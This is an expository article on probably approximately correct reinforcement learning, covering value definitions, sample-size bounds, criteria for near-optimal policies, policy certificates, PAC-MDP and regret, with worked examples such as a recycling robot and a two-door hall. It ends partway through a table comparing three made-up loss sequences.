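# Probably approximately correct reinforcement learning: how much experience an agent needs to act near-optimally in an unknown environment

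## Agents, environments and learning from samples

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Its uses include game playing, robotics, healthcare and the later stages of training large language models (Chen, Chi and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The agent usually starts without an accurate description of its environment and has to learn from experience, which can be slow, expensive or, in a clinical trial, dangerous to collect. Probably approximately correct (PAC) reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how much experience is enough. A PAC guarantee gives a number in advance. After that many samples, or with at most that many mistakes, the agent will very probably act almost as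 well as possible, whichever environment from a stated class it faces.

Kearns and Singh (2002) pointed out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that earlier results for general problems were asymptotic. For example, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, converges to optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often, but the theorem does not specify how to arrange those visits or how long they take.

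### The interaction loop and the value of a policy

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, here a number between 0 and 1. The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. These probabilities can depend on events arbitrarily far back in the history. For example, a door may open only if the agent pressed a button ten thousand steps ago. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of each possible action, based on the history. Together, an environment and a policy determine the probability of every possible future.

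The value of a policy π on a history h, written V^π(h), is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent follows π from h onwards. Over an endless future that sum can be infinite, and there are two common ways to keep it finite. The first is to divide experience into episodes of H steps, each beginning again from a starting state, so that no value exceeds H. The second is to discount future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, for some γ below 1, so no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). The quantity 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly how many steps ahead matter.

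Kearns and Singh make "roughly" precise with a short calculation. Cut the sum off after T steps. The part thrown away is at most

γ^T + γ^(T+1) + … = γ^T/(1−γ),

and since γ is at most e^(−(1−γ)), this remainder is no more than ε as soon as

T ≥ (1/(1−γ)) · log(1/(ε(1−γ))),

where log is the natural logarithm. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives 691 steps. An agent that ignores everything beyond step 691 misjudges a policy by at most 0.1, on a scale that runs to 100. Many proofs lean on this truncation, because it turns an endless problem into one of fixed length. Lattimore and colleagues put 8/ε in place of 1/ε, which keeps the neglected part below ε/8 and leaves room for other errors.

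Long-run average reward is a third criterion, but finite guarantees are harder to give for it. Kearns and Singh show why with an example of two states and a single action. State 0 gives no reward and leads to state 1 with a small probability Δ at each step, and state 1 gives a high reward forever. The long-run average is high, but even an agent that knows the environment fully waits about 1/Δ steps before it receives any reward. Discounting avoids this difficulty, but it gives early losses the most weight, and later success cannot make up for them. Kearns and Singh therefore require only that the agent come to hold a policy that is near-optimal from the state it is in at that point.

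Comparing bounds also requires checking how values are scaled. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies discounted values by (1−γ), so that they lie between 0 and 1 and ε is a fraction of the maximum. Chen and colleagues, like most recent work, leave out this factor, so values can reach 1/(1−γ). On their scale, an error of 0.1 is a much stricter requirement at γ = 0.99 than at γ = 0.5, and some of the powers of 1/(1−γ) in sample bounds come only from this choice of scale.

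### When the last state is enough

With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are about 10^30 histories of length 50, even without counting differences in reward. An agent will never see the same long history twice, so it cannot learn what follows from a history by averaging over repetitions. The standard solution is to assume that the current state summarises everything relevant. In a finite Markov decision process (MDP), there are S states and A actions, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state s and action a. A table of transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) and rewards r(s,a) then describes the environment. Because states recur, the agent can estimate the table's entries by averaging over repeated visits. At least one deterministic policy is also optimal from every state, and in the discounted case it can depend on the current state alone.

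A recycling robot, adapted from an example in Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates how values work in an MDP. The robot's battery is either high or low. When the battery is high, the robot can search for cans, which gives a reward of 1 and leaves the battery high with probability 0.8 and low with probability 0.2. At either level, it can wait for people to bring cans, which gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the battery unchanged. When the battery is low, the robot can also recharge, which gives a reward of 0 and always restores the battery to high. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

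The value of a state under a policy equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and for the policy "search when high, recharge when low" it reads

V(high) = 1 + 0.9 · (0.8 · V(high) + 0.2 · V(low)),
V(low) = 0 + 0.9 · V(high).

Substituting the second line into the first gives V(high) = 1/0.118 ≈ 8.47, and then V(low) ≈ 7.63. A robot that waits forever on a low battery collects 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5. Recharging is therefore better, although it earns no immediate reward.

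To find the best policy without guessing it, one puts a maximum over actions into the equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V*(s′) ].

Value iteration solves this by starting from zero and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The first round gives the robot values of 1 and 0.5, the second 1.81 and 0.95, and the third 2.47 and 1.63. These are also the best values attainable with one, two and three steps left. A robot on a low battery should wait if it has one or two steps left and recharge if it has three or more. So in episodic problems, the best policy generally depends on the step number as well as the state.

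All of this is planning, and it needs the table of probabilities. A learner has to get by with samples.

### Valiant's guarantee for classification

The theory of probably approximately correct learning began with a simpler task than reinforcement learning, which was to recognise whether a concept applies to given data. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) considered a learner that knows a class of candidate programs, one of which is correct, and receives random examples from some fixed distribution. Valiant calls the class learnable if a single algorithm, for every program in the class and every distribution, has probability at least 1 − 1/h of outputting a program whose error is at most 1/h. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in the size of the target program, the number of variables and h. The program it outputs may miss up to a fraction 1/h of the true cases, but must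 never accept a false one.

Valiant used a single parameter, h, for both the error and the chance of failure, but noted that two separate parameters would be more exact. Later work uses ε for the error ("approximately correct") and δ for the chance of failure ("probably").

His urn of marbles shows why such a promise can hold without any knowledge of the distribution. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble in unknown proportions, and one wants a sample that contains every type except some that together make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. Valiant proves that 2h(S + log h) draws suffice, with h = 100 here. For ten types, about 2,920 draws succeed with probability above 99 per cent, whatever the proportions. The sample may miss rare types, but this hardly matters when the test draws from the same urn, because those types will seldom come up.

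That last step fails in reinforcement learning, because the agent's own actions determine which data it sees. A robot that always waits will never learn how fast searching drains the battery. An action may be rare in the data only because the agent has avoided it, and it may be the best one available. Kakade adds that the agent observes only immediate rewards although its goal is long-term reward, and that training and testing are not separate, so time spent improving a policy is often time not spent using it.

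Errors also compound, because a small mistake about transitions affects the prediction of every later step, whereas in classification a wrong answer on one example doesn't change the next. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives a two-state example. In the true environment, state 1 always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1 at each step, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If the agent's model wrongly includes a 1 per cent chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward and can't be left, the estimated value is 1/(1 − 0.99 · 0.99) ≈ 50.3, about half the true value.

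The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh, gives a general bound on this damage. If the model's rewards are right and its next-state probabilities are off by at most ε_T in total absolute difference, the error in any policy's value is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)²). In the example ε_T is 0.02 and the bound is 99, which is nearly useless because values only range up to 100. Lobel and Parr attribute the looseness to an assumption in the usual proof that the model can misplace more probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They instead track how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Their bound is 49.7, which equals the error in the example, so no tighter bound is possible without further assumptions. An agent that plans optimally in the wrong model loses at most twice the bound when it acts in the real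 environment.

How badly errors compound in practice depends on the task. Some of the evidence comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. In the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), errors grew strongly with the horizon when learners trained only on recorded demonstrations, and less when the method let the learner recover from its mistakes. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding appears fairly benign in discrete problems but can be exponential in continuous control, where changing the learning procedure alone cannot remove it. Compounding is milder in finite MDPs, where the simulation lemma's bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, not exponentially.

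### What the agent knows, and where its data come from

In this theory, an agent in an "unknown environment" knows a class to which the environment belongs, but not which member it faces. The class might contain every MDP with 100 states and 10 actions, or it might be a list of N fully specified environments with nothing in common, as in the work of Lattimore and colleagues. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows the rewards and must learn only the transitions, though they add that this assumption can largely be relaxed. A Bayesian would also put a prior probability on each member and aim for good performance on average over the prior. A PAC guarantee needs no prior, but it has to hold for the least favourable member, so it can be very pessimistic for an easy environment.

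The amount of data an agent needs also depends on how it can collect that data. The most convenient source is a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action the learner chooses and returns a sample next state. The robot's designer could simulate searching with a high battery a thousand times without recharging. Such simulators exist for driving, robotics and games, and with them the learner doesn't have to find a way to reach informative states. The natural measure of data use is the number of calls to the simulator.

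Episodes with resets give the agent less control. It starts each episode in a given state, or in one drawn from a given distribution, and can reach other states only by acting. When the episode ends, it can try again. The amount of experience is the number of episodes, or of steps within them.

In the hardest setting, the agent learns from one unbroken stream of experience. If a mistake leads somewhere bad, the agent has to continue from there. Kearns and Singh treat this setting as the standard model of learning, and describe the "reset" button in earlier work by Fiechter as a simplification. Because there is no separate practice period, a natural measure is the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is not near-optimal. Chen and colleagues also study offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of records and cannot add to it.

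### How many coin flips?

Whatever the source, the agent ends up estimating probabilities from counts. The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias p. Flip it n times and take the fraction of heads as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality states that the estimate misses p by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Accuracy ε | Chance of failure δ | Flips that suffice |
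|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 381 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 726 |

Increasing accuracy takes many more samples than increasing confidence. The typical error of an average of n coin flips shrinks like 1/√n, because independent deviations partly cancel, so halving the error takes four times as many flips. The chance that the average is off by at least 0.1 falls exponentially with n, because the surplus of heads or tails would have to grow in proportion to n. At ε = 0.1, every additional 115 flips or so cut the bound on the chance of failure by another factor of ten. Many PAC bounds in reinforcement learning have the same form, 1/ε² multiplied by log(1/δ).

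Learning an MDP is like estimating the biases of many coins. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 1,000 state-action pairs, and one bad estimate might ruin the plan. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the estimates are independent. To estimate one coin for each pair, all within 0.1 and with a total failure probability of 0.05, it is enough to allow each estimate a failure probability of 0.00005. That takes 530 flips per coin, compared with 185 if there were only one coin. The total number of flips grows faster than the number of coins, but only by a logarithmic factor.

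An agent can plan without estimating each transition probability separately, because the Bellman equation uses the average value of the next state, which can be estimated directly for a fixed value function. Values run up to 1/(1−γ) instead of 1, which multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.1 requires 18,445 samples per state-action pair. Such figures are often higher than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. For a coin that lands heads 1 per cent of the time, the version in Chen and colleagues requires about 1,400 flips for an accuracy of 0.01, compared with 18,445 under Hoeffding's.

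Both inequalities assume that the samples are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. Neither condition holds when an agent chooses its actions based on earlier results. Proofs therefore use inequalities for martingales, which are running totals whose next change has expected value zero regardless of what has happened so far. Lattimore and colleagues use Azuma's inequality, which also has an exponential tail.

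## When a policy counts as near-optimal

An agent estimates its environment in order to act well, so a guarantee also needs a standard for acting well. Let V*(h) be the best value that any policy can achieve from history h onwards. A policy π is ε-optimal on h if

V*(h) − V^π(h) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the policy loss on h. It does not include rewards that the agent missed before h. If, after an early mistake, the agent will do equally badly whatever it does next, then V*(h) is as low as V^π(h) and any policy counts as near-optimal.

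The same policy can be near-optimal on one history and not on another, even if the agent is in the same place. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, describe an agent that crosses a grid with two rows, column by column. In each column an enemy occupies one of the two cells, and the agent earns 1 if it avoids the enemy. Each time the agent hits an enemy, the probabilities of finding an enemy in the upper and lower cells swap. Suppose the enemy is in the upper cell with probability 0.9 after an even number of hits and 0.1 after an odd number, and γ is 0.9. An agent that counts its hits can always take the safer row, and its value is 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9. An agent that always takes the lower row has a value of 8.28 after an even number of hits and 7.48 after an odd number. With ε = 1, its policy is therefore near-optimal only after an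 even number of hits.

### Which histories have to pass

The term "ε-optimal policy", when no history is specified, has at least four meanings in the literature. Ronca and De Giacomo require the inequality to hold on every history. Lattimore and colleagues require it only on the histories the agent meets, one per time step. Papers on episodic learning often require it only from the starting state. If the starting state varies, the usual requirement is that the average loss over starting states be at most ε, as in Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

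A small environment shows how the four differ. A robot starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to the workshop with probability 0.99 and to the cellar with probability 0.01. The right door leads to the attic. Going through a door takes one step and earns no reward, and the robot spends the remaining ten steps of the episode in the room it reaches. Each of the three rooms has a green button, which gives a reward of 1, and a red button, which gives 0. The best value from the hall is therefore 10. Two policies each take the left door and press green in all but one room, and ε is 0.5.

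| Requirement | Presses red in the attic | Presses red in the cellar |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible history | Fails (loses 10 in the attic) | Fails (loses 10 in the cellar) |
| Histories the agent meets, starting in the hall | Passes (loses 0) | Fails in 1 episode in 100 |
| From the hall only | Passes (loses 0) | Passes (loses 0.1) |
| On average, if 2% of episodes start in the attic and the rest in the hall | Passes (loses 0.22) | Passes (loses 0.098) |

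In the last row, the policy that presses red in the attic passes although it earns nothing in every fiftieth episode. A policy can be ε-optimal from the start of an episode and still not be ε-optimal at some later steps. For this reason, Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bounds for episodes do not carry over to an unbroken stream of experience.

Requiring near-optimality on every history is the safest choice if someone else will later put the agent in situations it never sought out. But the agent must then learn about places that are hard to reach. If the cellar came up once in a billion episodes, no learner could find out in reasonable time which button to press there. Ronca and De Giacomo can impose the requirement because a finite number of internal states summarises all histories in their class of environments. Their bound on learning time still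 grows with 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of reaching any given internal state within a set number of random actions. Kakade requires less. His guarantee for an agent in an unbroken stream of experience covers the states the agent visits, except for a limited number of time steps, and does not imply a good policy from every state.

When the loss is averaged over starting states, the guarantee for each state depends heavily on who chooses the distribution. If a starting state has probability w and the average loss is at most ε, the loss from that state is at most ε/w. At w = 0.02 and ε = 0.5 this cap is 25, more than the robot could lose. Raising w to 0.5 lowers the cap to 1. Kakade deliberately uses this effect in a setting where the learner can reset to a state drawn from a fixed distribution, and he recommends a distribution close to the states that a good policy visits.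 *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) also works with resets. It aims for a policy that is good from the initial distribution, and contrasts this with earlier work that added up losses along the learner's own path.

### The loss of the next action

A weaker criterion depends only on the agent's next action. Let Q*(h,a) be the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. The next-action loss of a deterministic policy π is V*(h) − Q*(h,π(h)), which is zero whenever the next action is optimal, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the grid, an agent that always takes the lower row has a next-action loss of zero after an even number of hits, but its policy loss is 0.72 because it will eventually hit an enemy and then keep taking the wrong row.

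To connect the two losses, add and subtract Q*:

V*(h) − V^π(h) = [V*(h) − Q*(h,π(h))] + [Q*(h,π(h)) − V^π(h)].

The first bracket is the next-action loss. Both terms in the second bracket begin with the same action, so the immediate reward cancels, and what remains is γ times the expected policy loss one step later. Applying the same split to that loss, and to the one after it, gives

V*(h) − V^π(h) = ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …,

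where ℓₖ is the expected next-action loss k steps ahead if the agent follows π. Kakade proves a more general identity, which compares any two policies in an MDP. If no next-action loss exceeds η, the policy loss is at most η/(1−γ), or Hη in an episode of H steps. To guarantee a policy loss of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 in this way, every single action must be within 0.001 of the best.

An agent that procrastinates reaches this limit. Suppose it can press a switch that gives a reward of 1 at this and every later step, or wait and earn nothing at this step. At γ = 0.99, pressing is worth 100. Waiting once and then pressing is worth 99, so the next-action loss of waiting is 1, or 1 per cent of the value of pressing. An agent that waits forever chooses an action within 1 per cent of the best at every step, but it never earns anything, so its policy loss is 100. An agent can also have a small next-action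 loss when it lacks the skill to follow up on its action. Q* is calculated as if all later play were perfect, so stepping onto a narrow bridge may count as the best action even for an agent that is certain to fall off.

Next-action losses are nevertheless easier to bound, and many proofs start from them. In a finite discounted MDP, Q* consists of SA numbers fixed by the environment, whereas V^π depends on everything the agent will do, including how it will respond to data it has not yet seen. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound one-step errors first, measured against the algorithm's current value estimates instead of V*, and then add them up. They ignore errors below ε(1−γ)/M for some M. With discounting, errors that small add up to at most ε/M even over an endless future, so if the total exceeds ε, larger errors must make up most of it. The proof then only has to limit how often larger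 errors occur.

The sum also limits the losses on later histories when the loss from the start is small. Without discounting, the total includes all losses from step k onwards, so the expected policy loss at step k cannot exceed the loss from the start. If the loss from the start is ε, the probability that the agent is on a history with a loss of c or more at step k is at most ε/c. The policy that presses red in the cellar loses 0.1 from the hall and 10 in the cellar, so the limit is 1 per cent, which is exactly how often the robot ends up there. With discounting, the limit weakens by a factor of γ per step. At γ = 0.99, a policy that collects nothing after step 691 can still be within 0.1 of optimal from the start. A requirement on the starting state is therefore poorly suited to an agent that runs indefinitely, which is a good reason to judge such an agent along its path.

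### Impossible histories and changing policies

The value V^π(h) is an expectation given that h has happened. Lattimore and colleagues compute the probability of a longer history given h by dividing its overall probability by that of h, which doesn't work if h has probability zero. For example, if a robot always takes the left door, every history that ends in the attic has probability zero. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) has the same problem with policies that depend on the history, and refers to a more technical definition that avoids it. Ronca and De Giacomo define the value recursively. For each possible next action, observation and reward, they add the reward to γ times the value on the longer history, then average the results. This needs only the policy and the environment's rule for what follows h, and that rule exists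 even if the agent would never produce h. A robot that would press red in the attic therefore has a value of 0 there.

Some histories are impossible under any policy, for example one in which the left door leads to the attic. The environment's rule after such a history can be changed without affecting anything that could happen. If a policy had to be near-optimal after these histories too, the difficulty of learning an environment would depend on how it was described, so it makes sense to require near-optimality only on histories that some policy can produce. Judging an agent only on the histories it encounters avoids this problem, at least with finitely many possible observations, because the agent almost surely never encounters a history of probability zero.

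The choice of π is less obvious when the agent is still learning. For Lattimore and colleagues, π is the entire learning algorithm, which maps every history to an action, so V^π(h) already accounts for any exploration and improvement still to come. Kakade evaluates learning algorithms the same way. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the value of the agent's current policy as if the agent would keep it forever. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) also evaluates the current policy. It argues that this is more natural because neither the rules of the MDP nor the optimal policy changes over time.

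Either of these criteria can give the larger loss. If an agent's current policy is to leave the switch alone, but its next update will make it press, the frozen policy loses 100 while the agent loses only 1. Another agent might currently earn the maximum reward of 1 per step, but be about to spend 50 steps on an unrewarded experiment, starting at the next step. Its frozen policy loses nothing, while the agent loses about 39. The frozen policy is the right one to evaluate if someone will copy it and run it unchanged. If the agent will keep learning while in use, the loss should include the reward it gives up in order to learn.

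Under that criterion, updating faster is not always better. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) notes that aggressive updates can harm exploration and let the policy drift towards a worse one. Zhang and colleagues design their algorithm to update rarely, so the policy usually stays the same for a few steps. This helps their proof, which sums errors along a path where the policy may change.

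### An absolute amount or a share of the maximum

Any policy is ε-optimal once ε reaches the maximum value, which is H or 1/(1−γ). Kakade scales values so that ε is a fraction of this maximum. He considers a fixed absolute ε unnatural because that fraction shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1.

Whether ε is an absolute error or a share of the maximum value has a large effect on sample bounds. Zhang and colleagues cite a lower bound on the number of steps at which a learner's policy is not ε-optimal. Ignoring constants, it is SA/(ε²(1−γ)³). For 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, an absolute ε of 0.1 gives 10^11 steps. If 0.1 is a share of the maximum, the absolute ε is 10 and the formula gives 10^7. Writing ε as η/(1−γ) turns the bound into SA/(η²(1−γ)), which is proportional to the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), rather than its cube. Similarly, a bound of SAH²/ε² episodes becomes SA/η² when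 ε is ηH, so it no longer depends on the horizon H.

Setting ε as a share of the maximum possible return can be too lenient, however. Suppose an episode has H = 100 steps and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. If ε is 1% of H, it equals 1, so a robot that never moves counts as near-optimal. A share of the attainable value, V*, would be more meaningful in practice, but V* is unknown before learning, so nobody can set ε that way in advance.

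### Measuring the loss

The value V^π at the start of an episode is easy to estimate by running the fixed policy repeatedly and averaging the total rewards. In the hall example the total lies between 0 and 10, so by Hoeffding's inequality 738 episodes are enough to estimate its mean to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. About seven of those episodes will pass through the cellar and none through the attic. An agent without resets cannot use this method and has to rely on states that recur or on a model.

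V* is harder, because trial runs of one policy contain no information about actions that the policy never takes. An average total of 6 might be the best possible or far below it. The solution is to bound the loss without knowing V* exactly. If the data support an upper estimate U of V* and a lower estimate L of V^π, and both hold with probability at least 1−δ, then

V* − V^π ≤ U − L

with at least the same probability. Once U − L is no larger than ε, the data certify the policy as ε-optimal. A large difference does not show that the policy is bad. It may be optimal already, with too little data to prove it.

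Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, build this calculation into the learning algorithm. Before each episode, the algorithm must output its policy, an interval for the policy's expected total reward, and a bound ε_k on the policy's loss from the start of the episode. With probability at least 1−δ, the interval and the bound must be correct in every episode. An algorithm could meet this requirement by always setting ε_k to H, so the definition also limits either the sum of the ε_k or, for every ε, the number of episodes with ε_k above ε. Earlier guarantees limit the number of bad episodes but do not identify them. With a certificate, a doctor could step in before a doubtful policy is used to treat a patient.

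Their main algorithm, ORLC, works in finite MDPs with episodes of H steps and the same transition probabilities at every step. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It counts how often each action has occurred in each state, and computes average rewards and transition frequencies.
2. Starting from the last step and moving backwards, it computes an upper and a lower value for every state and action. Each is the average reward plus the average upper or lower value of the next state. ORLC then adds a margin to the upper value and subtracts it from the lower one. The margin shrinks roughly like 1/√n after n visits.
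3. In each state it selects the action with the highest upper value.
4. It outputs the resulting policy. The lower and upper values of the starting state form the interval, and ε_k is the interval's width.

Suppose an agent has a single step, in which it presses one of two buttons. The first has paid out in 60 per cent of 1,000 trials and the second in 40 per cent of 100, with the numbers of trials fixed in advance. With joint confidence of 95 per cent, Hoeffding's inequality puts the first button's payout probability between 0.553 and 0.647 and the second's between 0.252 and 0.548. The intervals don't overlap, so at that confidence the first button is better. A certificate equal to the width of the first button's interval still allows a loss of 0.094, because the width measures the uncertainty about that button's payout probability.

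The lower value is harder to establish because ORLC derives its policy from the same data as its model. The policy's value is therefore random, and inequalities for a fixed target do not apply. The standard remedy bounds the total error in the transition probabilities and widens the interval by a factor of about √S. ORLC avoids most of this widening by centring the margin on V*, which does not depend on the data, and accounting separately for the difference between V* and V^π, using the gap between its own upper and lower values. The same gap also tightens the upper values, so computing certificates speeds up learning. The number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

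Dann and colleagues also tested a version for environments that vary between episodes with observable background information, such as a patient's history. In a simulation with 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps per episode, they changed the mix of backgrounds after two million episodes. Both the policy's loss and the certificate jumped. Their correlation was 0.94, though a high correlation does not show that they were close in size. This was also a favourable kind of change, because unfamiliar backgrounds widen the intervals automatically. If the transition probabilities changed, the old data would keep the intervals narrow around the wrong values. Certificates hold only if the environment belongs to the assumed class, and they cover the expected reward, so an individual patient can fare much worse.

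Later work has used other rules for when to stop learning. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) stops once the data identify the exact best policy with probability 1−δ. Such a rule could stop early with the two buttons above, but if both were equally good it might never stop, whereas a certificate would still shrink. *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes error bounds from the data so a learner can stop sooner in an easy environment. In a two-state example with γ = 0.99, its bound is 100 times smaller than the worst-case one. Dann and colleagues left certificates for risk, rather than expected reward, to future research. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) takes a step toward this with a stopping rule for an objective that gives bad outcomes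 extra weight. The rule again uses a computable bound on V* − V^π at the initial state.

Steier proposes deploying a policy only once its certificate is below the acceptable loss. The robot that presses red in the cellar would pass this test with a certificate for the starting state, because it loses only 0.1 from the hall. But ORLC computes upper and lower values for every state and step, so an operator could repeat the test during the episode. The robot would then fail on arriving in the cellar, before pressing anything.

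## What a PAC guarantee promises

A PAC guarantee applies to a learning algorithm before it has any data, whereas a certificate bounds the loss of one policy after the data are collected. The probability 1−δ refers to runs of the algorithm in one fixed environment, which vary because of randomness in the transitions, the rewards and any random choices the algorithm makes. The guarantee may fail in at most a fraction δ of runs, and it places no limit on what happens in the runs where it fails.

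Several different guarantees are called PAC. To compare them, suppose the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, and let Δ_k be that policy's loss from the start of the episode, averaged over starting states. Some criteria restrict the sequence of losses Δ_1, Δ_2, Δ_3 and so on, while others concern only a policy that the algorithm returns at the end.

### Return one good policy and stop

Fiechter introduced the first version of the PAC guarantee for reinforcement learning in 1994. Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann (2023) give its current form in *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning*. An algorithm is (ε,δ)-PAC on a set of MDPs if, for every MDP in the set, with probability at least 1−δ, it stops after a finite number τ of episodes and returns a deterministic policy whose loss is at most ε. Researchers now call this task best-policy identification, although the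 policy only has to be near-optimal when ε is greater than zero. The number τ, called the sample complexity, varies from run to run. The definition requires only that τ be finite, so a useful guarantee also needs a bound on it.

In *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning*, Tirinzoni, Al-Marjani and Kaufmann (2022) divide such an algorithm into a sampling rule, a stopping rule and a recommendation rule. They analyse BPI-UCRL, which, like ORLC, computes upper and lower values and plays the policy that looks best by the upper ones. It stops when the two values of the starting state differ by at most ε, and returns the policy that looks best by the lower ones, which the agent may never have played. Losses during learning do not count, which is reasonable if the agent learns in a simulator but not if it learns by treating patients.

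The guarantee must hold for every MDP, so an algorithm can't meet it with a lucky guess. An algorithm that returns "always press green" without playing any episodes is right in the hall with two doors, but it fails wherever green is the wrong button. For the same reason, an algorithm must explore even when there is nothing to gain. Al-Marjani and colleagues describe an MDP in which all actions give the same reward. Every policy is optimal there, but the algorithm can't stop until it has ruled out similar MDPs in which one action is better.

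### Count the mistakes

For an agent in one unbroken stream of experience, Kakade's 2003 criterion counts mistakes instead. Fix ε, and let A_t be the agent's policy from time step t onwards. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps t at which

V^(A_t)(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε,

where s_t is the state the agent is in. The agent never has to stop.

Strehl, Li and Littman used this count to define a standard for algorithms, which *Model Based RL and Exploration in RL/MDPs* (Parr, 2024) reproduces. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, the count stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) with probability at least 1−δ. It is efficient if its memory and computing time per step are also polynomial.

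A PAC-MDP agent may make its last mistake after a billion good steps, whereas Valiant's learner makes all its errors before it outputs a program. The criterion also doesn't measure the size of mistakes, as Parr points out, so a step with a loss just above ε counts the same as a disaster. A disaster from which the agent can never recover may even count less, because V* falls too.

For episodic problems, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, count episodes. Let N_ε be the number of episodes, over an endless run, in which Δ_k exceeds ε. They call an algorithm (ε,δ)-PAC if

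P(N_ε > F) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The same label therefore covers both a promise to return one policy and a promise to make few mistakes. The logarithm makes this version stricter than PAC-MDP in one respect. At δ = 0.000001, 1/δ is a million, whereas log(1/δ) is about 14.

### What "polynomial" rules out

The polynomial requirement is meant to exclude methods that need exponentially more data as the problem grows. For example, an agent might face a corridor of 50 doors, each with two buttons. One button opens the door, and the other sends the agent back to the start and ends the episode. The only reward lies behind the last door. An agent that presses buttons at random gets through once in 2^50 episodes on average, or about 10^15. Trying every policy in turn is no better in the worst case. An agent that remembers which buttons worked and always heads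 for the first door it has not yet solved needs at most about 100 episodes, because there are only 100 buttons to test.

A polynomial bound can still be too large to be useful in practice. For R-MAX, an early PAC-MDP algorithm, Strehl, Li and Littman give a bound of S²A/(ε³(1−γ)⁶) mistaken steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10^20 steps. At a million steps per second, the agent could act badly for about three million years without violating the guarantee. The number of states may also be exponential in the number of variables that describe a state. For example, a robot with 100 on-off sensors has 2^100 possible readings. Being PAC-MDP is therefore a minimum standard, and much of the later theory tries to lower the exponents.

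### Regret, and all accuracies at once

Regret takes the size of losses into account. After T episodes it is

R(T) = Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_T.

A bound on expected regret limits the average of R(T) over runs, whereas a high-probability bound limits R(T) in all but a fraction δ of runs. Either bound is informative only if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode goes to zero. For episodic MDPs, the lowest achievable worst-case regret grows in proportion to √T.

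Dann and colleagues proposed a further criterion, uniform-PAC, which requires that

P(there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(1/ε)) ≤ δ,

where F is again polynomial in 1/ε, S, A, H and log(1/δ). The difference from ordinary PAC lies in the order of the quantifiers. An ordinary guarantee fixes ε, and the algorithm may use that number to decide when to stop learning. Under uniform-PAC, one algorithm has to serve every ε, and in all but a fraction δ of runs its mistake counts must respect the bound at every accuracy simultaneously.

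### Three loss sequences

Suppose episodes have 10 steps, so that no loss exceeds 10, and consider three made-up sequences of losses. Plateau loses 5 in each of the first 100 episodes and 0.09 in every later one. Lapses loses 10 in every episode whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and nothing in the rest. Decline loses 5/√k in episode k. Assume that each algorithm produces its sequence in every run, so that δ plays no role.

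| | Plateau | Lapses | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After 10,000 episodes** | | | |
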